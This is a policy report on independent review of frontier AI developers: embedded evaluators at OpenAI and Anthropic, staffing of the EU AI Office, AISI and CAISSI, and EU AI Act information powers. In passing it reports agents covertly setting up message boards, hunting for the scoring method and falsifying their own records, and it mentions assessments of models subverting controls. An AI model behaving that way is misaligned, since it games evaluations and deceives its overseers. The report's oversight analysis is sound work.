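Tests can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Wijk and colleagues point to an AISI incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. They cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If so, the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, and a body that tests several companies' models is well placed to notice that.

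### Testing a model and reviewing a framework

A government institute could measure very accurately how well OpenAI's Astra attacks computer systems. The result would help show whether OpenAI had placed the model at the right level, but it would not establish whether the company had specified the required safeguards before continuing development.

The institute also would not have judged whether OpenAI set its "Critical" threshold low enough. In its early paper, however, AISI said it wanted to define dangerous capabilities itself and decide in advance which test results would count as reaching them. With such a standard, an official could compare a company's threshold with the government's, instead of only checking the model against the company's threshold.

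Companies' descriptions of outside scrutiny tend to cover only model testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The respected bodies that a company lists as having tested its model may not have reviewed its framework.

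Model tests also have limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents. The Hugging Face incident fits her description, because a test of one isolated agent could not have shown what over a thousand would do once they found a way to communicate.

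### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, the two leading American developers promised outside reviewers more lasting access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its staff, models and records. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

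Reviewers' independence proved hard to write into contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

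Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside reviewers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

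On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. OpenAI's announcement, which ITPro covered in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

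| Reviewer | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Paid by Anthropic; early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
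| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; pre-approved employees; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run only; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers; no public results on models used only inside the company |
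| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI gives outside assessors much less access than an employee has. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

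The rules on using what employees say could matter even more. Under Apollo's terms, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable.

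This rule may be tolerable for a study of how models behave, since Apollo can often confirm a remark by running its own tests. It would be a serious obstacle in an adherence review. Suppose an employee said that managers had approved a release before the safety committee saw the results. If no document recorded the order of events, Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it.

In practice nobody has asked Apollo to look into such things. Mowshowitz observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer because it covers company practices as well as models, but it excludes legally privileged material. That exclusion could matter because the key question under California's law is whether a company complied with its framework, so some of the frankest internal discussion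 of compliance may take place between managers and lawyers.

### Control by the company under review

Critics object that the company under review selects the reviewer, restricts what the reviewer sees and can let the arrangement lapse. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) makes this objection to both the Hugging Face investigation and the November agreements. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors themselves announced most of the terms the article criticises.

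Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which it is paying for, illustrates the problem of selection. The two companies had already set up a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. METR would meet it more easily, but its footnote on the Hugging Face report shows that a non-profit can also feel pressure to keep a company's goodwill.

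The Hugging Face case is the critics' best evidence on access. OpenAI chose the dates and the first set of transcripts, and it excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. But it supplied far more data when the researchers pointed out gaps, and the second and third visits greatly improved the report. The researchers got those visits by asking and could not have required them. A company with more to hide could have ended access after the first two days, leaving the public with estimates from 285 selected transcripts.

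OpenAI's agreements are mostly short pilots, and what happens after they end depends on the company. Transluce and OpenAI share an "intent" to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR's broader study of OpenAI's monitoring is pending until the two agree on its scope. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's current assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

Employees can also lose access to the reviewers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, reviews that depend on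 candid interviews suffer, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Defenders of these arrangements reply that limited access still produces evidence nobody could get otherwise, and the cases support this. Without access, the public would not know that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly looking for the scoring method, or that some had learned to falsify their own records. Anthropic would probably have fixed the weaknesses in its monitoring later, if at all. The findings were not especially flattering to the companies, and the reviewers published at least their main conclusions.

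Companies also have legitimate reasons to be careful about access. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-level access to several developers' systems would be an attractive target. That risk is a good reason to withhold model architecture and customer data, but a much weaker reason to exclude a question such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. A reviewer could answer that question on OpenAI's premises and hardware, where the Hugging Face team answered its other questions.

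Invited reviewers have been valuable on the questions that companies let them ask. None of these reviews has reported that a company broke its safety framework, but that is very weak evidence of compliance, because the Hugging Face team had no permission to assess safeguards and OpenAI's four new assessors have other assignments. OpenAI could change this without a new institution or much more access. It could ask METR or Apollo, whose staff are already on site, to establish from dated records when the company specified the safeguards for Astra and whether development continued in the meantime, and let them publish the answer.

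## Staff, budgets and recruitment in government bodies

A government body could set its own questions, unlike invited reviewers, who may examine only the questions the company allows, but it would need enough people who know how to answer them. The European Union has a few dozen specialists to enforce its AI law. Britain has a much bigger team but no law on frontier AI. In the United States, the federal testing centre has a small budget and no permanent director.

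### How many reviewers the work would take

Staff numbers are hard to judge without an estimate of the workload. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a body reviews 12 frameworks, each revised twice a year, and each revision takes six person-weeks to review (a person-week is one person's work for a week). The companies also publish a total of 48 model reports a year, each of which takes ten person-weeks to check. A full-time reviewer works about 42 weeks a year.

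frameworks: 12 × 2 × 6 = 144 person-weeks

model reports: 48 × 10 = 480 person-weeks

reviewers needed: (144 + 480) / 42 = 14.9

About 15 people could do this. If each report takes 40 person-weeks instead of ten, the body needs 49:

(144 + 48 × 40) / 42 = 49.1

Both cases involve the same number of reports and differ only in the depth of the review. Ten person-weeks would give five people two weeks to read a report, check its statistics and send questions to the developer. Forty would give them eight weeks, enough time to rerun some of the tests and try to get stronger performance from the model.

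Reviewing the frameworks alone would take only three or four people, even with two revisions a year. This is consistent with SaferAI's experience, where four researchers scored all twelve frameworks. Governments could therefore afford to hire enough people to review the published texts, but checking the evidence behind the model reports would take far more staff.

A body could save effort by studying only some reports in depth. If it spent 40 person-weeks on each of 12 reports and ten on each of the other 36, it would need 23 or 24 reviewers. Similarly, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants European regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The companies' own test results would be a poor guide for choosing the 12 reports because they may understate what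 a model can do.

These figures are based on a workload spread evenly through the year. If several developers release models in the same month, reviewers will either fall behind or review less thoroughly. Officials in California, New York and Illinois will also have to read many of the same documents to apply their states' laws, so each state would need a similar team unless they share the work.

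### The AI Office

Early plans for the AI Office called for more than 140 staff, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 by September 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160. But some months later, before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had "more than 140", according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. In August 2026, a Commission official put the number at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The office had apparently either missed its recruitment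 target or lost people almost as fast as it hired them.

Most of the European AI Office's staff do not supervise frontier developers. The office also promotes the development and adoption of AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers, and some of these units have dealt with subjects such as robotics, innovation policy and AI for societal good.

The AI safety unit, known internally as A3, supervises the most advanced models. Estimates of its staff range from about 35 to over 40, a difference that hardly matters. Virkkunen said it had over 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 on 28 July. The Croatian news site tportal, citing a Politico report from 1 August, gave 37, and Dagens PS published an outside researcher's estimate of about 35. In late September the New York Times reported about 40,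 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The sources may have counted contractors, vacancies or support staff differently.

On 31 July, Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. If these are all new posts in the safety unit, they would roughly double its size. But the unit already had about that many staff, so the Commission may have been counting them as its new enforcement team. The New York Times' figure of about 40, two months later, fits this reading, although new recruits might not have arrived yet.

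With the invented workload above, 37 people would have 1,554 person-weeks a year. After reviewing the frameworks, they could spend 29 person-weeks on each model report if they did nothing else. The unit also prepares guidance, talks to companies and may have to run investigations. If these tasks took up half its time, it would have 13 person-weeks per report. That would be enough to read each report carefully and ask some follow-up questions, but not to test every model in depth.

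The office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the pool of qualified evaluators is even smaller than the unit itself. He adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more staff than the office and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office's workload may also grow. As proposed, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would make the office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models.

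### Pay and hiring in Brussels

The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the AI Office, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming prices and the distribution of European technology funds. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, tportal reported.

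The head of an enforcement unit has to get decisions through the Commission and defend them against well-funded companies, and a career official probably knows how to do that better than a machine-learning researcher would. But another senior person then has to supply the technical judgement. The office created the post of lead scientific adviser for this purpose, but it was still vacant in September 2025, nine months after applications had closed.

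In 2024, *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, by Petropoulos and Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warned that the office would struggle to attract good people without a well-qualified scientific leader. It added that the Commission was very unlikely to find one among its own officials. The prediction was only partly right, because even before the safety unit had a permanent head, it recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Keeping such people has been harder. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. At least two other members of the office moved to AISI in 2025.

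The office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

The Commission struggles to hire for reasons beyond money. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe has few suitable AI experts, and that many prefer the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. Hiring also takes several months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

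In autumn 2026, the EU held a competition through its general recruitment system, seeking to hire 240 AI specialists and 254 cybersecurity specialists across its institutions, not just for the AI Office. Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* reported that pay would start at €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year. Candidates first take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test on their subject and a writing test. These tests are a reasonable way to sort many applicants fairly, but none would show whether a candidate can draw out the full ability of a model that underperforms in testing, which is the skill an evidence review most needs.

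The salary looks competitive with many university posts, so the Commission might gain more, at least at first, from hiring faster and easing the citizenship rule than from trying to match OpenAI's pay, which it could never do.

### The case for 160 supervisors

In a report, the policy organisation Pour Demain found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement duties, according to Christoph, and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. That is about four times as many people as the safety unit has now, and more than the whole office has.

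Other estimates are similar. Dagens PS reported that the work would probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 across the compliance and safety units combined. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) described an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030. This agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, because the groups work on the same issue and read one another's reports, and the letter gives the same figure and date as Pour Demain.

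A figure like this has to rest on how many models the office will supervise and how thoroughly it means to review them. Under the invented workload, 160 people would have 6,720 person-weeks a year. Even if they spent half of that time on guidance, investigations and court cases, they could devote 67 person-weeks to each of the 48 reports:

(6,720 / 2 − 144) / 48 = 67

A staff of 160 would be far too large for an office that only reads documents, but about right for one that tests most of the models itself, investigates suspected breaches and defends its decisions in court. The number of reports could be much higher than 48 by 2030, or lower if only a few companies can still afford to train frontier models.

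Supporters of a larger office disagree about what the extra staff should do. Touzet wants them to focus on the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS against putting all the Commission's resources into cybersecurity and loss of control after a summer of dramatic incidents. If the office also covers discrimination and other rights issues, it will need different experts, and 160 staff will be able to examine each model in less depth.

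Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thinks money alone won't be enough. According to tportal, he wants the Commission to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct communication channels. The New York Times reported that staff and budget limits had already hampered enforcement of the Act. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

### The UK AI Security Institute

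AISI began in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer gives for the AI Office, although the two sums may cover different periods. The British government gave it another £240 million in 2025. A Bloomberg column in Mint in September 2026 put its annual budget at about £66 million. At that rate, the 2025 grant would last between three and four years. On 24 October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

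In August 2025 AISI said it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them in technical roles. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in the Indian Express, gives "roughly 100 employees". That is probably a count of technical staff, since the September column also put their number at more than 100. Comparisons with the AI Office vary widely depending on the figures used. AISI's 250 employees are about six times the staff of the safety unit but less than twice the staff of the whole AI Office. An opinion piece in European Business Review claimed that a single country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, which is plausible for some of these comparisons but wrong for others.

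AISI has been able to hire quickly because the government exempted it from many civil service rules. It can pay more than most of the civil service and employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, described the aim as building something like "great startups within government". Its hires include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard. He would have needed an EU passport to apply for a similar job in Brussels.

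Many recruits took a pay cut to join AISI, which suggests that some experts will accept a lower salary for interesting work and early access to new models. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model after its announcement in April 2026, and it published results within six days. The AI Office could offer some of the same attractions, now that it can require companies to give it access.

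A House of Commons committee concluded in November 2026 that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation from companies and on its continued ability to find talent. The committee proposed a separate regulator with legal powers, while AISI would continue to supply technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). This division makes sense because it would be awkward for a body that needs companies' goodwill to get access to their models to punish them as well. But the new regulator would want many of the same specialists as AISI. It could avoid taking them by first hiring auditors, investigators and lawyers, who are easier to find and whom an adherence review needs anyway.

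AISI's employees also work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the column in Mint. They may discuss their worries in private, but Parliament and the public usually hear only what the institute decides to publish.

In October the British government announced a biosecurity lab to develop countermeasures against new pathogens. The government will contribute £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. The lab is separate from AISI and is not responsible for reviewing frameworks. But officials who want advice on a developer's biology tests may well consult its scientists, whose lab could get as much as two-thirds of its funding from the two companies.

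### The American testing centre

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. AISI spends roughly £264,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. At that rate, CAISSI could support about 28 people. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance costs $1 million or more, so ten would use up CAISSI's entire annual budget. The free model use in the Hugging Face investigation alone was worth 4% of that budget.

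The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since been acting director. An acting director with another full-time job is poorly placed to recruit specialists or resist political pressure.

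CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. This is a bigger loss than the budget figure suggests. The centre may still be testing models and giving the results to officials, but academics and civil society groups can't use the results or check them for mistakes, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened a finding.

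In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report from 12 October, had similarly described plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so White House involvement may go back to the spring.

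Supporters say a closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official also attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. These arguments have some merit, since a testing centre is of little use if nobody consults it. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, added that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from privacy and civil rights.

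AISI answers to ministers but still publishes research that outsiders can examine, so reporting to political leaders does not by itself make a testing body unreliable. If CAISI resumed publishing, with a rule that its scientists decide the technical content, its reporting line would matter less.

In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or change its purpose. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

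The AI Office is exposed to political pressure as well. It is part of the Commission, which also manages trade relations with the United States. In July, President Trump threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has examined whether the Commission should hand its enforcement of digital law, including the AI Act, to an independent agency. That could protect decisions from trade disputes, but an agency set up now might spend its first years recruiting while the AI Office was still short of staff.

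| Body | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | About 145 people | August 2026 | All staff, including those who promote AI |
| AI Office | 35 to just over 40 people | Mid-2026 to September 2026 | The safety unit, in all roles |
| AI Office | €46.5 million | 2025 | Funding, over an unstated period |
| AISI | About 250 people | August 2025 | All staff |
| AISI | More than 100 people | September 2026 | Technical staff |
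| AISI | About £66 million | September 2026 | Annual budget |
| AISI | £120 million | October 2026 | New funding on top of earlier grants |
| CAISSI | $10 million | November 2026 | Annual allocation |

Other countries, including Japan, India and Singapore, have founded similar institutes. They could each do less work by sharing results. The brief *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that the AI Office and AISI have overlapping mandates and share several functions, and sets out four ways they could deal with each other, from close collaboration to deliberate separation. If AISI has already spent six weeks testing a model, the AI Office gains little by repeating the same tests. It still has reason to check a few of them, because two bodies that always rely on the same test will make the same mistakes.

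### Regulators with many other duties

Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI. On 4 February 2026, three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights: the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they considered the law on AI-related discrimination largely sufficient but lacked the capacity to enforce it, so they mostly reacted to problems instead of looking for them.

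Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounts to a 35% cut after inflation. Restoring its original value would take a budget of £26.3 million:

£17.1 million / (1 − 0.35) = £26.3 million

The difference, £9.2 million a year, is less than a tenth of the new money that AISI received in October. The EHRC would have to spread the £9.2 million across all its work, of which AI is a small part. Regulators asking Parliament for money have an interest in describing their budgets as too small, but it is easy to verify that a budget has not changed in fourteen years.

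The three regulators could judge whether a framework overlooks discrimination or surveillance, though with their current budgets they would probably do so only after someone complained. Rights organisations have the most to contribute on these subjects but have no official powers. None of the regulators is likely to judge whether a biology threshold is low enough.

The three regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single AI regulator, arguing that each of them knows its own field best. Four regulators already share staff and knowledge through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020. Their argument is sensible for applications such as recruitment software. It is less convincing for frontier developers, because a dangerous model does not belong to any one sector and the three regulators cannot block a new AI product before release. The Commons committee that reported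 in November found gaps in the law, but it was looking at dangerous models, while the regulators' answer in February was about discrimination and rights.

### Interviews in six places

In early 2026 Fathom, an American non-profit, commissioned more than 50 interviews with policy leaders, regulators, civil society groups and people in industry to find out what makes a country ready for independent checks on AI. The interviews covered Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) concludes that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to compare across countries.

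The design can identify common concerns, but it cannot support precise comparisons. Fifty interviews in six places average about eight per place, or two from each of the four groups. A ranking could easily have changed if Fathom had spoken to a different regulator in Canada or a different company in Singapore. Fathom also campaigns for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems under government supervision. A consistent pattern across countries supports its case for introducing them widely. Fathom takes no money from corporations, so its interest in the result concerns policy rather than profit.

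A government that licensed private verifiers would still need expert officials. It would have to tell good verifiers from bad ones, which would take at least a few people who could do the verification themselves.

### Measuring expertise

Headcount is a poor measure of expertise because reviewers with different specialties cannot replace one another. Virkkunen said most of the AI Office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for assessing a model like Mythos but much less useful for judging a virology test.

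Suppose each of the 48 model reports in the invented workload needs three weeks from someone who understands biology tests. The body would then need 144 weeks of this work a year, or three to four such specialists. With only one, it could complete 14 reports in a 42-week working year, and hiring 30 more lawyers or security experts would not raise that number.

According to Petropoulos and Reddel, Britain and the United States both made recruiting people with experience at frontier companies a key performance indicator for their institutes in the early days. In under three months, AISI hired people with more than 50 years of such experience combined. This measure is more informative than team size, but it has problems. Fifty years could mean 25 people with two years each or five people with ten. The measure does not count expertise in biology, auditing or law. It also rewards a public body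 for hiring from the companies it examines, and some of those recruits may own shares in a former employer or hope to return.

A public body could instead publish how many of its staff can lead each kind of review without outside help. The AI Office, for example, might report that it has two people who can lead a biology evidence review and none who can lead an adherence review. It would not have to name anyone, which matters because the Commission does not identify junior officials. A public body could also report how long senior posts have been vacant, how many specialists left during the year, and how many reviews it finished at each level of depth.

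A practical test would be better still. Another institute could write a realistic report on an AI model, hide faults in it, and ask the body to review it under normal conditions. The report might claim "no successes" after only 20 attempts, leave out a human baseline, or describe tests on a different version of the model from the one released. The share of faults the reviewers found would be direct evidence of their skill, and the faults they missed would indicate what expertise to hire next. Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States already belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Christoph notes, and could run such exercises together through it. The exercise would cover only the kinds of fault somebody thought to include, so the organisers would need to keep adding new ones from real cases.

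## Legal powers to obtain evidence and their first uses

Even a reviewer who could spot every fault in a practice report would need to see the real documents, and until August 2026 reviewers nearly always needed the company's invitation to do so. The European Commission can now demand documents and access to models. American states can punish a company for ignoring its own framework, but they have weaker means of finding out whether it did. Britain has some of the world's most experienced testers but no legal right to test a model before its release.

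### What companies must give the AI Office

The EU AI Act places some duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have further duties under Article 55. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that release their weights openly have the same duties, as the news site Arab48 explained in October. Providers get more time to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

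The Code of Practice requires a company that signs it to write a framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework. By the time the company puts a model on the European market, it must also submit a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, with its reasons for going ahead. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. The office can read material that SaferAI and the other graders of published frameworks do not see.

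The code also requires companies to have outsiders evaluate their models. A company can skip this if its new model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may use the second exception often.

Signing is optional. Meta has declined, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to Christoph, the Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information than signatories get.

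### From a letter to a recall

Article 91 allows the Commission to ask a provider for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

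The office can hold talks with the company before evaluating a model or ordering a change. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Such settlements could produce better safeguards quickly, but the office would need to know enough to recognise when a promise is easy to make but not useful.

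The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million (€15 million / 0.03). Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

Legal commentators disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to answer a request. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, while the law firm article on Mondaq gives the full 3% or €15 million. Mondaq is very probably right, because Article 101 lists ignoring a request alongside the other infringements by model providers. Mondaq traces the lower figures to Article 99, which concerns providers of AI systems who mislead national authorities. The difference matters because a company hiding a serious breach might find it cheaper to pay the lower fine than to answer.

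These powers are better suited to examining models and documents than to finding out how a company behaves. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but only for certain AI systems, such as products a company builds on its own model. An official checking whether managers saw the test results before approving a release might have to rely on documents and written answers.

It is also uncertain how far the powers cover models that a company never sells. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Once a model is on sale, the office can at least ask how it was developed.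 The office's powers are less clear for a model that stays inside the company, like the internal research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information under Article 91 within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date is more convincing because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, he quotes the title of the document, and 29 August was a Saturday.

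One group of requests concerned safety and security: how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor them after release. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

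News reports often merged the two groups. Arab48, for example, wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. According to Mondaq, the figure of 30 refers to the copyright requests. Probably far fewer companies had to answer detailed safety questions, since few make models with systemic risk. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

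The document was titled "Simple request for information". In European law, a simple request is the milder of two forms, and the other is a request by formal decision. According to Mondaq's explanation of the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. If the request comes by decision, the Commission can also fine the company for an incomplete reply.

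It is less clear that this distinction applies to models. Article 91 requires every request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 101 makes no obvious exception for simple requests. A company that stayed silent could argue that the title made its answer voluntary, and the Commission could respond by issuing a decision. According to Virkkunen, the companies that received the safety questions answered them, so nobody has had to settle the point.

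On 11 September the Commission also mentioned its strongest power. When a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. It would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, the only ones a recall there could affect.

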